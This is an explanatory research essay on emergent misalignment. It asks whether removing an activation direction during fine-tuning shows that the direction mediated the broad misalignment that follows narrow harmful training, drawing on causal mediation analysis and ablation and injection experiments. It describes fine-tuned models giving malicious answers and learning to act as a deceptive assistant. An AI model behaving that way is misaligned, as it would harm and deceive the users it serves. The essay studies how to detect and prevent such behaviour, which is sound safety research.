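# Why matching held-out behaviour cannot show that an ablated direction mediated unwanted generalization

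## Background: removing or adding a direction during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training that adapts an existing language model to a particular task. The developer supplies examples, often a few thousand, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights until its answers resemble them. Some methods change every weight, while others, such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), train only small matrices added alongside the original weights. With either kind of method, the examples teach one narrow task, but the model may also start to act differently on prompts quite unlike them. Held-out behaviour is how the model acts on those prompts. An unwanted generalization is a change in held-out behaviour that the training caused and the developer did not want.

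For example, a model trained on insecure code can fit the data by learning only to write code with vulnerabilities, or by learning to "be the type of assistant who would deceive users", as Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi put it in their forum post *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*.

Since 2025, researchers have tried to prevent unwanted generalization by editing the model's internal activations during fine-tuning. They remove or add a direction that seems to represent the unwanted trait, then stop the edit when training ends. The finished model often does not show the trait. It is harder to determine whether this success also reveals how the trait would have spread.

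### Emergent misalignment and how judges score it

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with vulnerable code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They named this effect emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes the examples as ordinary requests whose answers contain flaws, such as SQL injection holes, that no comment discloses. A control set answers the same requests safely. Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the vulnerable code was presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment went away.

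The other standard dataset, bad medical advice, has about 7,000 harmful answers to health questions and a matched set of good answers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that bad advice on law, personal finance or car maintenance has about the same effect as bad medical advice, and a stronger effect than insecure code. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model fine-tuned on wrong car-maintenance advice listed "Rob a bank" first when asked for quick ways to make money.

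To measure the effect, researchers put open-ended questions to the fine-tuned model and have a second language model score each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. Answers that score under 30 for alignment count as misaligned, provided they score 50 or more for coherence. Nadaf (2026) explains in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the minimum coherence score keeps degenerate text from counting as misaligned.

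A high coherence score does not show that a model is competent. The judge's instructions, which *Conditional misalignment* (2026) prints in full, allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100 if it is coherent, so a model that has forgotten a good deal but still writes fluently will pass.

The resulting percentages need some care:

- They depend on the questions. Betley and colleagues found 20% of answers misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48.
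- They depend on the denominator. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the insecure-code experiment on an open model, they got 6.6% of coherent answers, or 4.8% of all answers.
- The judge's scores can be coarse. Nadaf found that his judge used only about ten distinct alignment values, so a cut-off at 30 mostly counted how often it wrote one particular number. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) instead averages over the probabilities that the judge assigns to every possible score.
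- The floor is not always zero. In *Position* (2026), roughly 5% of coherent answers met the definition after fine-tuning on aesthetic or scatological preferences, with no malicious content in the data.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each one. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the open model that Nadaf studied, the list has 5,120 entries and passes through 48 layers. Each layer computes an update from the list and adds it back in. The running total is called the residual stream, and h is its value at one token and one layer.

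A direction is a vector in this space of activations. If u is a unit direction, the dot product u·h measures how much of h lies along it. Much work on steering assumes that a trait or concept corresponds to a direction, so that a larger u·h goes with more of the trait. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls this the linear representation hypothesis. Several directions together span a subspace, which may better capture a trait that one direction captures badly.

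Researchers find candidate directions in three main ways.

Some researchers use contrasting prompts. They prompt the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and take the difference between the average activations. Nadaf kept the response text identical in both conditions and changed only the preceding description of the speaker, from reckless to cautious, so the wording of the response could not account for the difference.

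Researchers can find a direction by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. They run both versions on the same text and either average the differences in activation, as in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), or use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the differences vary most.

*Sparse autoencoders* are auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a very large dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, has its own direction. Wang and colleagues started with 2.1 million latents, shortlisted the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

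A direction that shifts during fine-tuning may have no influence on the behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, therefore also test whether pushing the original model along each candidate direction induces misalignment, and whether pushing the misaligned model the other way reduces it. Passing shows that the direction can control the behaviour in a model whose weights are fixed, but not that fine-tuning produced the behaviour through that direction.

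A direction can also affect behaviours that its label doesn't name. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, added a "hallucination" direction during fine-tuning and found that it changed the models' compliance with harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination.

### The two operations

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along u:

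h ← h − u(u·h)

Since u has length one, the new h has a dot product of exactly zero with u. The edit subtracts 3u if u·h was 3, and adds 3u if it was −3. Ablation can therefore push activations towards the trait if u·h was negative.

During training, ablation also changes the gradient, which the optimizer uses to adjust each weight to reduce the error on the training examples. If g is the gradient at the edited activation, then by the chain rule the gradient at the unedited activation is g − u(u·g), which also has no component along u. Earlier layers therefore receive no signal through this point to increase or decrease their output along u. Later layers are not trained to use u from this point either, because their input along it is always zero.

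To ablate a whole subspace, researchers take perpendicular unit vectors that span it as the columns of a matrix Q and replace h with h − QQᵀh. In an experiment on an already trained model, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) projected out one direction at all 80 layers, because later layers can write the component back after an edit at a single layer. During training, the model can also get around the edit by rerouting, which means learning the same behaviour through directions that the edit does not cover. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) deliberately induces rerouting by ablating every refusal direction found so far, so that the model develops a new one.

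Steering adds a fixed multiple of a vector v:

h ← h + cv

The size of the coefficient c sets the strength of steering, and its sign sets whether steering pushes towards the trait or away from it. Unlike ablation, steering shifts every token by the same amount. It also passes the gradient back unchanged, since adding a constant to h does not alter how the sum responds to small changes in h.

Either edit can be applied to a finished model as it generates text, but the argument here concerns edits made during fine-tuning and removed afterwards. *Training-time ablation* projects the direction out on every forward pass of fine-tuning. *Preventative steering* adds the trait's direction during fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) likens preventative steering to a vaccine because the edit supplies the shift that the weights would otherwise learn from the data.

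It is odd that both methods work, since one removes the trait's direction and the other adds more of it. A commenter raised this point under the forum post on concept ablation fine-tuning, and the replies are relevant to several of the explanations below.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced this form of training-time ablation in 2025. Their forum post, *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, sets out the method. In the version that uses PCA, the steps are these:

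1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the training data, or on the fine-tuned model's replies to generic chat prompts, and record the difference in activations.
2. Extract the principal components of that difference. Read the text on which each one scores especially high or low, and select those that look like the unwanted concept.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the same, unmodified data, with the selected subspace projected out of both the activations and the gradients.
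4. Take the projection away and test the model on the narrow task and on held-out prompts.

The version with sparse autoencoders differs in the first two steps, where researchers sort the latents and interpret a top group. Neither version uses examples of the held-out misbehaviour, so a developer could in principle apply the method without having seen it.

Step 2 depends on someone's judgement. For insecure code, some of the vectors responded to text about illegal activities, violence or secrets. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) automated the choice by having a language model rate each component's relevance to the unwanted concept from 0 to 100, and ablated those that scored at least 70.

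Casademunt and colleagues reported that the resulting models still wrote insecure code but were less misaligned, by a factor of 18 for one model and 6 for another.

### The inference and its rivals

Researchers ablate a direction throughout fine-tuning, then run the finished model without the ablation. On held-out prompts, it behaves like a model without the unwanted trait, either the original model or one fine-tuned on harmless data. Researchers usually conclude from this that the direction mediated the trait, meaning that the training data would otherwise have produced the behaviour by changing activations along that direction.

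Nadaf makes nearly the same argument. He calls a persona subspace necessary for broad misalignment to form, because the misalignment fell to zero when he projected that subspace out during fine-tuning, while projecting out a random subspace of the same rank made no difference. He also reports that the projection abolished the narrow behaviour he was training, and says he cannot tell whether it removed a misalignment structure or the capacity to represent a character at all.

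The same reasoning appears outside alignment research. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026), blocking artifact-related latents during fine-tuning improved a clinical prediction model, while blocking an equal number of mortality-related latents made it worse. The paper presents this as a sign of targeted steering "rather than generic regularization". This comparison is better evidence than a single ablation alone, but blocking the same number of latents may not remove the same amount of activation.

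Five other explanations could produce the same held-out result:

- Lost capacity: training under ablation left the model unable to produce the behaviour, whichever route the behaviour would have taken.
- Implicit regularization: the edit acted as a general constraint that kept the model near its starting point, and other directions would have served as well.
- A lower effective learning rate: each training step moved the model less far than the chosen step size suggests.
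- Weaker training fit: the model learned the fine-tuning data less well, and so had less to generalize from. In the limit, as Riché and colleagues note, a learning rate of zero prevents emergent misalignment trivially.
- A change in what is left to learn: the edit itself accounted for part of the training data, so the weights had less reason to encode the trait, an effect that Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, call "explaining away".

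## Why one behavioural result fits several causes

Researchers in medicine and the social sciences faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did. A trial can show that a drug works without showing how, and statisticians have spent decades working out what a claim about mechanism requires. Their definitions apply fairly well to fine-tuning and show where the inference from ablation to mediation fails.

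### Direct and indirect effects

A potential outcome is the result that a unit would show under some condition, whether or not anyone imposes that condition. In fine-tuning, the unit is a starting model with a fixed training recipe and random seed, and the condition is the choice of data. Call the harmful dataset d1 and a benign one d0. Two functions describe what could happen:

- M(d) is the component u·h on held-out prompts after fine-tuning on d. Strictly, it is one number per token and layer, but a single number is enough for the argument.
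- Y(d, m) is the rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning on d, if the component had the value m.

After ordinary training the component has whatever value the data produced, so researchers can observe Y(d1, M(d1)) and Y(d0, M(d0)). The total effect of the harmful data is the difference between them:

Y(d1, M(d1)) − Y(d0, M(d0))

The indirect effect is the part that runs through the direction:

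Y(d1, M(d1)) − Y(d1, M(d0))

The mediated effect is how much misalignment falls when the component of the model trained on harmful data is set to the value it would have had after benign training. The remainder, Y(d1, M(d0)) − Y(d0, M(d0)), is the direct effect, which includes every other route. If Y(d1, M(d1)) were 30%, Y(d1, M(d0)) 10% and Y(d0, M(d0)) zero, the direction would mediate 20 of the 30 percentage points.

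These definitions come from *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001). Pearl's indirect effect instead keeps the treatment at its reference level and changes only the mediator. Here, that means giving the benign model the harmful model's component, and the effect is Y(d0, M(d1)) − Y(d0, M(d0)). *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) defines both versions, and the two can give completely different results.

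In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. If the treated patient stops taking aspirin, the whole benefit disappears, so on the first version aspirin transmits all of the effect. Giving aspirin to an untreated patient does nothing, so on Pearl's version it transmits none. For the same reason, adding a direction to an untouched model and removing it from a misaligned one test different things. Removing it fits the mediation claim better, because that claim is about what the misaligned model's misalignment depended on.

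The difficult term is Y(d1, M(d0)), which combines the data from one world with the component from another. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, note that a trial could reveal it if the experimenter could return each subject to their state before the first treatment. This is usually impossible with patients, for example because the outcome might be death. Robins and Greenland showed that a trial that randomizes only the exposure cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Imai and colleagues showed that when the mediator and outcome each take two values, the range of indirect effects that fits the data from such a trial always includes zero, however large the sample.

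The treatment may also change another variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) explains that the natural indirect effect then cannot be identified from the data without further assumptions, even if researchers have measured that variable. Fine-tuning always creates this situation, because the training data change many weights that affect both the component and the answers.

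Language models partly avoid this problem because they can be copied. A researcher can train one copy on each dataset, then replace the harmful copy's component with the benign copy's while both process the same text. This comes close to observing Y(d1, M(d0)) for finished models, but training-time ablation is a different experiment.

### What an ablation run measures

Write W(d, a) for the final weights after training on d, with a = 1 if the projection was on during training and a = 0 if it was off. Write f(W) for the rate of misaligned answers from a model with weights W and no edit. The drop that researchers report is

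f(W(d1, 0)) − f(W(d1, 1))

and the indirect effect in the finished model is

f(W(d1, 0)) − f(W(d1, 0), with the component set to M(d0))

Both expressions start from the ordinary misaligned model. The indirect effect subtracts the same model with its weights unchanged but one component altered, whereas the ablation comparison subtracts a model with different weights.

At the first training step, the projection sets the component to zero, which need not equal M(d0). Pearl makes the same point about a drug that causes headaches. Preventing the headaches the drug causes is not the same as setting headache to zero, since people also get headaches for other reasons. A direction that stands for recklessness may likewise carry ordinary information that a harmless model uses. Nadaf tested for this before his main experiment. He would have treated removal as close to no edit if the original model's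 median projection had been below 5% of the layer's activation scale on every axis of his subspace. At least one axis reached 5%, so the projection removed something the model already had before it was trained on any bad advice.

The projection also changes how the optimizer updates the weights. Later layers receive different inputs, which changes the loss on each example and the gradients, even for weights that have no special connection to u. The second step then starts from different weights, and the differences build up over hundreds or thousands of steps. By the end, W(d1, 1) may differ from W(d1, 0) almost anywhere.

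Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, describe an ablation that changed the course of training. They trained small transformers to label an image by matching it to one of two labelled examples. The networks do this with attention heads that find the match and copy its label. In some runs, they switched off all but one of the eight heads in the second layer from the first training step. All of these networks reached the same near-perfect training performance as the full network, but their loss fell suddenly at a later point in training than the full network's did. Anyone who had stopped training between the two falls would have seen the full network solve the task and the ablated one fail, and might well have concluded that the missing heads were necessary.

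The researchers remove the projection when training ends. The component then takes whatever value the new weights give it, which could be zero, M(d0) or something else. So the experiment does not hold the mediator fixed when it measures the outcome.

The reported drop is therefore the total effect of the ablation, by every route. This is a valid causal effect, but the mediation claim is about the effect of the training data, not the effect of the ablation.

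The drop can serve as an estimate of the indirect effect only under an assumption that Imai and colleagues call consistency, which says that manipulating the mediator affects the outcome only through the mediator. They stress that without this assumption, an experiment that manipulates the mediator provides no information about the mechanism. In one of their examples, a study used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the brain while people decided whether to accept unfair offers of money. Every participant wore the same apparatus, and none knew whether it was stimulating them, which made it more plausible that only the change in brain activity mattered. A model cannot guess that it is in an experiment as a person might, but ablation leaves much more room for other pathways. Each of the five rival explanations describes a way for consistency to fail.

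A network can be designed to satisfy the assumption. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, attach a module to a frozen network so that the input can reach the output only through a set of labelled concept vectors. This makes the direct effect zero by construction. In an ordinary language model, u is one direction among thousands, and information can reach the output without passing through it.

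Researchers often strengthen the case by showing that harmful training raises the component and that raising the component in a fixed model increases misalignment. Imai and colleagues call this the causal-chain approach and show that it can fail too. Suppose that fine-tuning raises the component only on half of the held-out prompts, and the answers depend on the component only on the other half. Both effects are then positive when averaged over all prompts, but the indirect effect is zero on every prompt. The average indirect effect can even be negative when both average effects are positive, as Imai and colleagues note.

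Robins and Greenland's results still allow a trial that randomizes both the exposure and a way of blocking the mediator to estimate how much of the disease such blocking would prevent, even when exposure and mediator interact. A training-time ablation similarly supports a claim about how much misalignment a particular edit prevents in a particular training recipe. That may be all that matters to a developer who only wants a safer model.

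### Learning a trait and expressing it

"The direction mediated the generalization" can be a claim about learning, that fine-tuning needed the direction to produce the trait. It can also be a claim about expression, that in a model with the trait, the direction's activation causes the trait to appear in its answers. The two are easy to confuse in papers and forum discussions, but an ablation run provides very different evidence about each.

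Most work on mediation inside neural networks concerns expression, meaning how a trained model produces a behaviour. *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation* (Doan, Le and Nguyen, 2026) describes steering as a process in which inputs produce internal activations, some of which transmit a behaviour to the output. The weights stay fixed, the prompt is the treatment, and the natural test is an edit at generation time. The formula for the indirect effect above also concerns expression, because it defines M in the finished model.

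For the claim about learning, M must be the component's whole history during training. The relevant comparison would be a run on harmful data in which the component had, at every step, the value it would have had in a benign run. Changes to the final weights are then not a flaw in themselves, because the direction is supposed to act through them. Training-time ablation is closer to this comparison than to one that tests expression, but it replaces the benign history with zeros, blocks the gradient along u and removes whatever else the model used the direction for.

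Neither claim implies the other. A direction might be essential early in training, when it offers the quickest way to reduce the loss, and become unnecessary as later steps build the same behaviour into other weights. Ablating it during training would then prevent the trait, but ablating it in the finished model would do little. Conversely, a finished model may depend heavily on a direction that was only the most convenient one, and training would have produced the trait another way if that direction had been ablated.

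Singh and colleagues' networks come close to the second pattern. In the full network, one head emerged first and became the strongest, and it could reach 98% accuracy with all the other heads in its layer turned off. But each of the other heads also learned the task when trained on its own. A finished network can therefore rely mostly on a component that it didn't need in order to learn the task.

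Nadaf writes that his training-time arm measures what the weights learned in the subspace's absence. He ran a separate experiment on the finished model, which gave a noticeably weaker result. Many uses of the argument, however, draw conclusions about the finished model from training-time evidence alone.

### How far the result should move the odds

Even a claim limited to learning has to compete with the rivals, and the behavioural result does little to settle that competition. Bayes' rule shows how little. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities that they gave to the evidence:

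posterior odds = prior odds × P(result | mediation) / P(result | rival)

Suppose a large drop in misalignment has probability 0.9 if mediation is the correct explanation, and 0.8 if a rival such as lost capacity is correct. The likelihood ratio is 1.125. If the two explanations start out equally likely, observing the drop raises the probability of mediation from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If all five rivals are included, each as likely as mediation at the start and each giving the drop a probability of 0.8, the probability of mediation rises from about 17% to 18%.

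The exact figures are illustrative, but they would have to be very different for the drop to be strong evidence of mediation. If the rival explanation had predicted the drop with a probability of only 0.1, the same result would raise the probability of mediation from 50% to 90%. But all five rivals are on the list because they also predict few misaligned answers.

The outcome measure makes this worse because the original model gives almost no misaligned answers. Anything that keeps the model near its starting point, or stops it from playing a malicious character, will give a rate close to zero. Matching the benign control is therefore an easy test to pass, since a model will match it whether it failed to acquire the trait for the proposed reason or for some other reason.

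In Nadaf's question-by-question results, the ordinary fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers on 58 of 83 groups of questions, at rates from just above zero to nearly half. With the subspace projected out during training, the rate was zero on all 83, and the alignment scores clustered in a single high peak. He notes that either removing a route shared by all the questions or raising alignment uniformly would produce this pattern.

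Repeating the experiment helps only a little. At a likelihood ratio of 1.125, 25 independent successes would be needed to raise the probability of mediation from 50% to 95%. Successive runs are also not independent evidence. If the projection worked in the first run by damaging the model's capacity, it will probably do so again in the second, so a second success is now likely under both hypotheses.

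### More prompts of the same kind

A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the same quantity, the average rate of misaligned answers on that kind of prompt after that intervention. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats scores from experiments on a model's internals as averages over a stated population of inputs and interventions. Under one of the bounds it uses, estimating such an average to within two percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 4,600 independent samples, and estimating it to within one point takes about 18,400.

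Nadaf scored 2,100 answers from his ablated models and found no misaligned ones. Another 20,000 clean answers to similar questions would rule out a small residual rate of misalignment, but they would not show whether the ablated direction had mediated the misalignment or the models had lost capacity, because both explanations predict clean answers.

A large enough sample of the same prompts would separate two explanations only if they made different numerical predictions, such as 0% and 2%, and none of the explanations here is precise enough for that. Different prompts help when the explanations predict different answers. The predictions might differ on a request to write a convincing villain, which a model with lost capacity should handle badly.

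### Why a failed ablation does not refute mediation

If researchers ablate a direction during training and the misalignment appears anyway, that can be strong evidence that the direction did not mediate it. The competing explanation in this case is that the trait spread through other directions. Suppose the ablation would fail with probability 0.9 under that explanation and 0.1 under mediation. A failed ablation would then move even odds to 9 to 1 against mediation.

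That calculation assumes that the researchers removed the right thing. If there is a 50% chance that they removed the wrong thing, and a wrong ablation fails nine times in ten, then the probability of failure under mediation is 0.5, and the odds move only to about 36 to 64. How much evidence a failure provides therefore depends largely on the quality of the direction and the edit, and there are several reasons to doubt both.

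The direction may have been extracted from the wrong model. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), researchers took a misalignment direction from a copy of the open model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct trained on insecure code, and ablated it in a copy trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose significantly from its base rate of 4.48%, whereas ablating the medical model's own direction reduced it. Both ablations were done after training, so they concern how misalignment is expressed, not how it is learned. Even so, an experiment using only the insecure-code direction would have led to the wrong conclusion.

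The edit may also act at the wrong point. Nadaf projected his subspace out of the weight gradients, so that the matrices writing to the residual stream could not update along it. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the projection. Projecting the same subspace out of the activations had reduced misalignment to zero. The comparison is imperfect because the gradient runs trained only two kinds of matrix and the activation runs trained seven, but the gradient result alone would have seemed to refute the subspace's role in misalignment.

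Zero can be the wrong value to set the component to. Suppose M(d0) is −3, M(d1) is 0, and the change from −3 to 0 produces all of the misalignment. The direction then mediates the entire effect, but setting the component to zero in the finished model changes nothing because it is already zero.

Finally, other parts of the network may compensate for the one that is missing. When Singh and colleagues turned off single heads in their trained network, accuracy fell by about a percentage point for the strongest head and hardly changed for the others. Yet several of these heads could do most of the task alone. They concluded that knock-out tests alone can lead researchers to dismiss components that do perform the function.

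## The case that the direction mediated the generalization

The case for mediation is strongest when researchers test both removing and adding the direction. They remove it during training on harmful data and check whether the trait still forms. They also add it to a model that never saw the harmful data and check whether the trait appears. They repeat each experiment with a random direction as a control. If removing the target direction reduces the trait, adding it produces the trait, and the random direction does neither, it is hard to argue that the target direction is merely correlated with the trait.

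Researchers usually describe removing the direction as a test of necessity and adding it as a test of sufficiency. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses both terms cautiously. Ablation can suggest that a behaviour needed a feature on the inputs tested, and steering can suggest that the feature is enough to produce the behaviour in one context. The template comes from a 2024 study of refusal, in which Andy Arditi and colleagues found that ablating a single direction stopped models from refusing and that adding it made them refuse. They made both edits to finished models. Nadaf also added the direction to a finished model, but removed it during training.

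### Removal and injection in one model

Nadaf extracted his subspace from the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using contrasting prompts about medicine, finance, sports and code. He kept up to four axes at each of three middle layers and saved them to disk before training any of the models in the experiment, so the subspace cannot be a by-product of that training. Casademunt and colleagues take their directions from an already fine-tuned model, so a direction could reflect some by-product of the training.

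He then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, with three random seeds per condition. After ordinary training, 27.7% of answers were misaligned. The rate was 0.0% when he projected out the subspace on every forward pass, and 27.5% when he instead projected out a random subspace of the same rank at the same layers. The random-subspace run also reproduced the ordinary model's pattern across questions, including a peak of 48% on the same question.

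The misalignment rate stayed near zero with longer training, though it should eventually have risen if the projection had only delayed the misalignment. After two passes through the data, it was 0.024%, compared with 25.3% for an ordinary run of the same length. Ordinary training had reached 30.0% after a quarter of one pass. Nadaf also switched to a dataset of reckless advice on extreme sports, where the rate was 0.0% with the projection and 25.9% without it.

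The subspace also overlaps with the assistant direction, which tracks how far a model acts as its default helpful persona. Their average cosine was 0.565, so the projection might have changed assistant behaviour in general. Nadaf made the subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction and repeated the run. Misalignment was still 0.0%, and the average alignment score was 92.4, compared with 34.0 after ordinary training. The overlap therefore doesn't explain the result, though other general abilities might still depend on the subspace.

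For the injection, Nadaf added the subspace's leading axis to the untouched model's activations at the same three layers while it answered questions. He measured the dose as a fraction of the typical length of an activation vector at each layer. Misalignment was 0.0% at a dose of 0.10, 0.3% at 0.15, 5.6% at 0.20, 19.8% at 0.25 and 45.4% at 0.30, with at least 98% of answers still coherent. A random vector of equal length produced no misaligned answers at any of these doses. At 0.50, the target axis left only 4.7% of answers coherent.

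The removal took out up to four axes at each layer, but the injection used only one, so the axis that can produce misalignment may not be the one whose absence prevented it.

### Similar tests in a larger model

Drake and Eberstadt ran their own versions of these tests on Qwen2.5-32B. Most used a single direction, the average activation on misaligned answers minus the average on aligned ones, taken from models fine-tuned with LoRA on insecure code. The table compares their rates of misaligned answers with Nadaf's.

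| Experiment | No edit | Target direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf: removed during training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Nadaf: removed only at generation | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Nadaf: injected into the untouched model, dose 0.30 | 0 of 400 answers | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| Drake and Eberstadt: removed during training, mean of three seeds | 5.1% | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| Drake and Eberstadt: removed only at generation | 21.4% | 9.8% | about 22% |
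| Drake and Eberstadt: transplanted into the base model | 0.55% | 3.55% | 0.90% |

Their training-time ablation cut misalignment by about three quarters, and misalignment was lower than under random ablation in every seed. The effect is smaller than Nadaf's but cleaner, because the ablation left more of the narrow behaviour intact. In the seed for which they give both figures, the ablated model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of cases, against 10.4% under random ablation, whereas Nadaf's ablated model lost its narrow behaviour altogether.

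The generation-time test required a model with more misalignment to remove, so it used one fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Ablating a direction extracted from that model's own answers reduced misalignment by roughly half. Ablating the insecure-code direction in the same model did not reduce it.

In the transplant, Drake and Eberstadt took a direction from a fine-tune of the instruction-tuned model and injected it into the raw base model, which shares only pretraining with the source. Misalignment in the recipient therefore can't come from the weight changes made in fine-tuning the source. The recipient's misalignment rate was 3.55%, well above the rate for a random direction and above the 0.38% for a sentiment direction of equal length. Three more training seeds averaged 2.83%, against about 1.1% for random directions. They excluded a fourth because its model gave only one misaligned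 answer, too few to define a direction.

These effects are small. On twenty other questions, the transplant gave 6.3%, compared with 3.4% for a random direction and 3.8% for no injection. Steering sparse autoencoder latents can produce larger effects. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered individual latents in four open-weight models, inducing misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and bringing misaligned models back almost to baseline.

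### What the random controls rule out

The random runs make Nadaf's result much more informative than a drop in misalignment alone. If any constraint on the activations would have kept the model near its starting point, the random subspace should have reduced misalignment too. Suppose the observed pattern (a large drop with the target, none with the random subspace) has a probability of 0.05 under this explanation and 0.8 under mediation. Even odds then become 16 to 1 in favour of mediation.

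Those figures are again illustrative, and they apply only to a constraint that works equally well in every direction. The random subspace matched the target's rank but not the amount of activation removed, so regularization could still explain the result. Nadaf also drew the random subspace once and reused it for all three seeds, so the three runs test only one random projection.

The evidence barely weakens the lost-capacity explanation. Suppose the model uses this subspace to play any reckless character. Removing it would then prevent misalignment, removing a random subspace would not, and adding it would produce misalignment. These are all the observed results, and mediation predicts them no better than lost capacity does. Even the injection result doesn't favour mediation, though it seems like independent support.

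### What an injection shows

An injection shows that a direction can produce the trait, but not that fine-tuning used it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that finding one pathway that changes the behaviour does not identify *the* mechanism, because other pathways may be equally sufficient. Vetter and colleagues, for example, found more than one latent that could induce misalignment. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that an injection may also bypass the upstream computation that would normally create the feature.

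The size of the shift also matters, because measuring Pearl's version of the indirect effect means giving the component the value that harmful training would have given it. Nadaf instead set his doses by the length of the whole activation vector. At the top dose, the injected model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of eight standard questions, by 36 percentage points on average. The injected shift at that dose was probably larger than the shift that training produced, or acted differently.

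Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied a latent in Gemma 2 2B that is more active when a prompt names a person or film the model has no information about. Earlier work had shown that steering with this latent makes the model decline to answer, and Che and Li reproduced the effect. They then copied the latent's value from a prompt about an unknown entity into a matched prompt about a known one. This barely increased how often the model declined. The rate rose only when they pushed the latent beyond the values it takes on ordinary prompts.

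Installation tests a direction by copying a value in, and removal tests it by replacing the value with the one from the opposite case. For a direction separating known from unknown entities, installation had a strong effect in Llama 3.1 8B and removal had a weak one. In Gemma, removal had the stronger effect. A strong result on one test therefore poorly predicts the result on the other, even for directions with the same label.

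Drake and Eberstadt found a similar split for misalignment. They built a second direction, a persona vector, from prompts that told the untouched instruction-tuned model to be evil or ethical. Injecting it into that model raised misalignment from zero to 11.5%. But ablating it in the finished medical-advice model did not reduce misalignment, which was 27.3%, compared with 21.0% without ablation and 10.1% when they ablated the model's own direction. This failure is not conclusive, because the most effective layers for the persona vector were at the very end of the network, where the edit acts directly on the output.

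By contrast, injecting the insecure-code direction into the same instruction-tuned model at the same strength produced no misaligned answers in 800. Yet removing it while that model trained on insecure code prevented most of the misalignment. A researcher who relied on injection alone would have preferred the persona vector to the direction whose removal reduced misalignment in training.

When Drake and Eberstadt steered towards the insecure-code direction throughout full fine-tuning on insecure code, the finished model was misaligned 0.50% of the time, the same as without steering. I think this is only weak evidence that the direction is insufficient to cause misalignment, because steering during training may leave the weights with less to learn.

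### Whether training moved the direction

Mediation also requires the harmful data to change the component. Removal and injection can both succeed without establishing this.

Drake and Eberstadt measured the shift along the misalignment direction by comparing activations before and after LoRA fine-tuning. In the instruction-tuned model, the overall shift had a cosine of +0.11 with that direction after training on insecure code, and about zero after training on secure code. The weight changes showed the same pattern. The share of the update's size that lay along the direction was 3.7 times the chance level for insecure code and 1.7 times for secure code.

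The first measurement is somewhat circular, because the direction came from the misaligned answers of fine-tunes like these and the measurement used those same answers as its test text. On text produced without any misalignment data, the cosine after insecure-code training was slightly negative, at −0.04. It was still higher than after secure-code training, and the indirect effect depends on the difference between M(d1) and M(d0), not on their signs. The link remains, but it is weaker than the first measurement suggests. The weight changes showed no comparable concentration for the independently built persona vector.

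### Directions from other training data

If one general misalignment direction mediated the effect, then ablating it should reduce misalignment regardless of which harmful dataset caused it. The Olmo experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* is evidence against a single general direction. In the medical-advice model, ablating the insecure-code direction raised misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%, while ablating the model's own direction lowered it to 1.30%.

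The failure is less surprising given the angles between the directions. In Olmo, the average cosine was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04, or nearly perpendicular, between those from medical advice and insecure code. Format seems to account for part of the difference. When the researchers rewrote the medical advice as code while keeping its content, the resulting direction in Qwen2.5-32B had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original direction.

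Near-perpendicular directions would explain why the ablation didn't work, but not why misalignment more than tripled. The medical model's activations may have had a negative component along the insecure-code direction, so that setting it to zero pushed them towards misalignment. Other unrelated ablations might also have raised the rate, since the comparison didn't include a random direction. In Drake and Eberstadt's medical model, ablating the insecure-code direction neither removed the misalignment nor caused such a large change.

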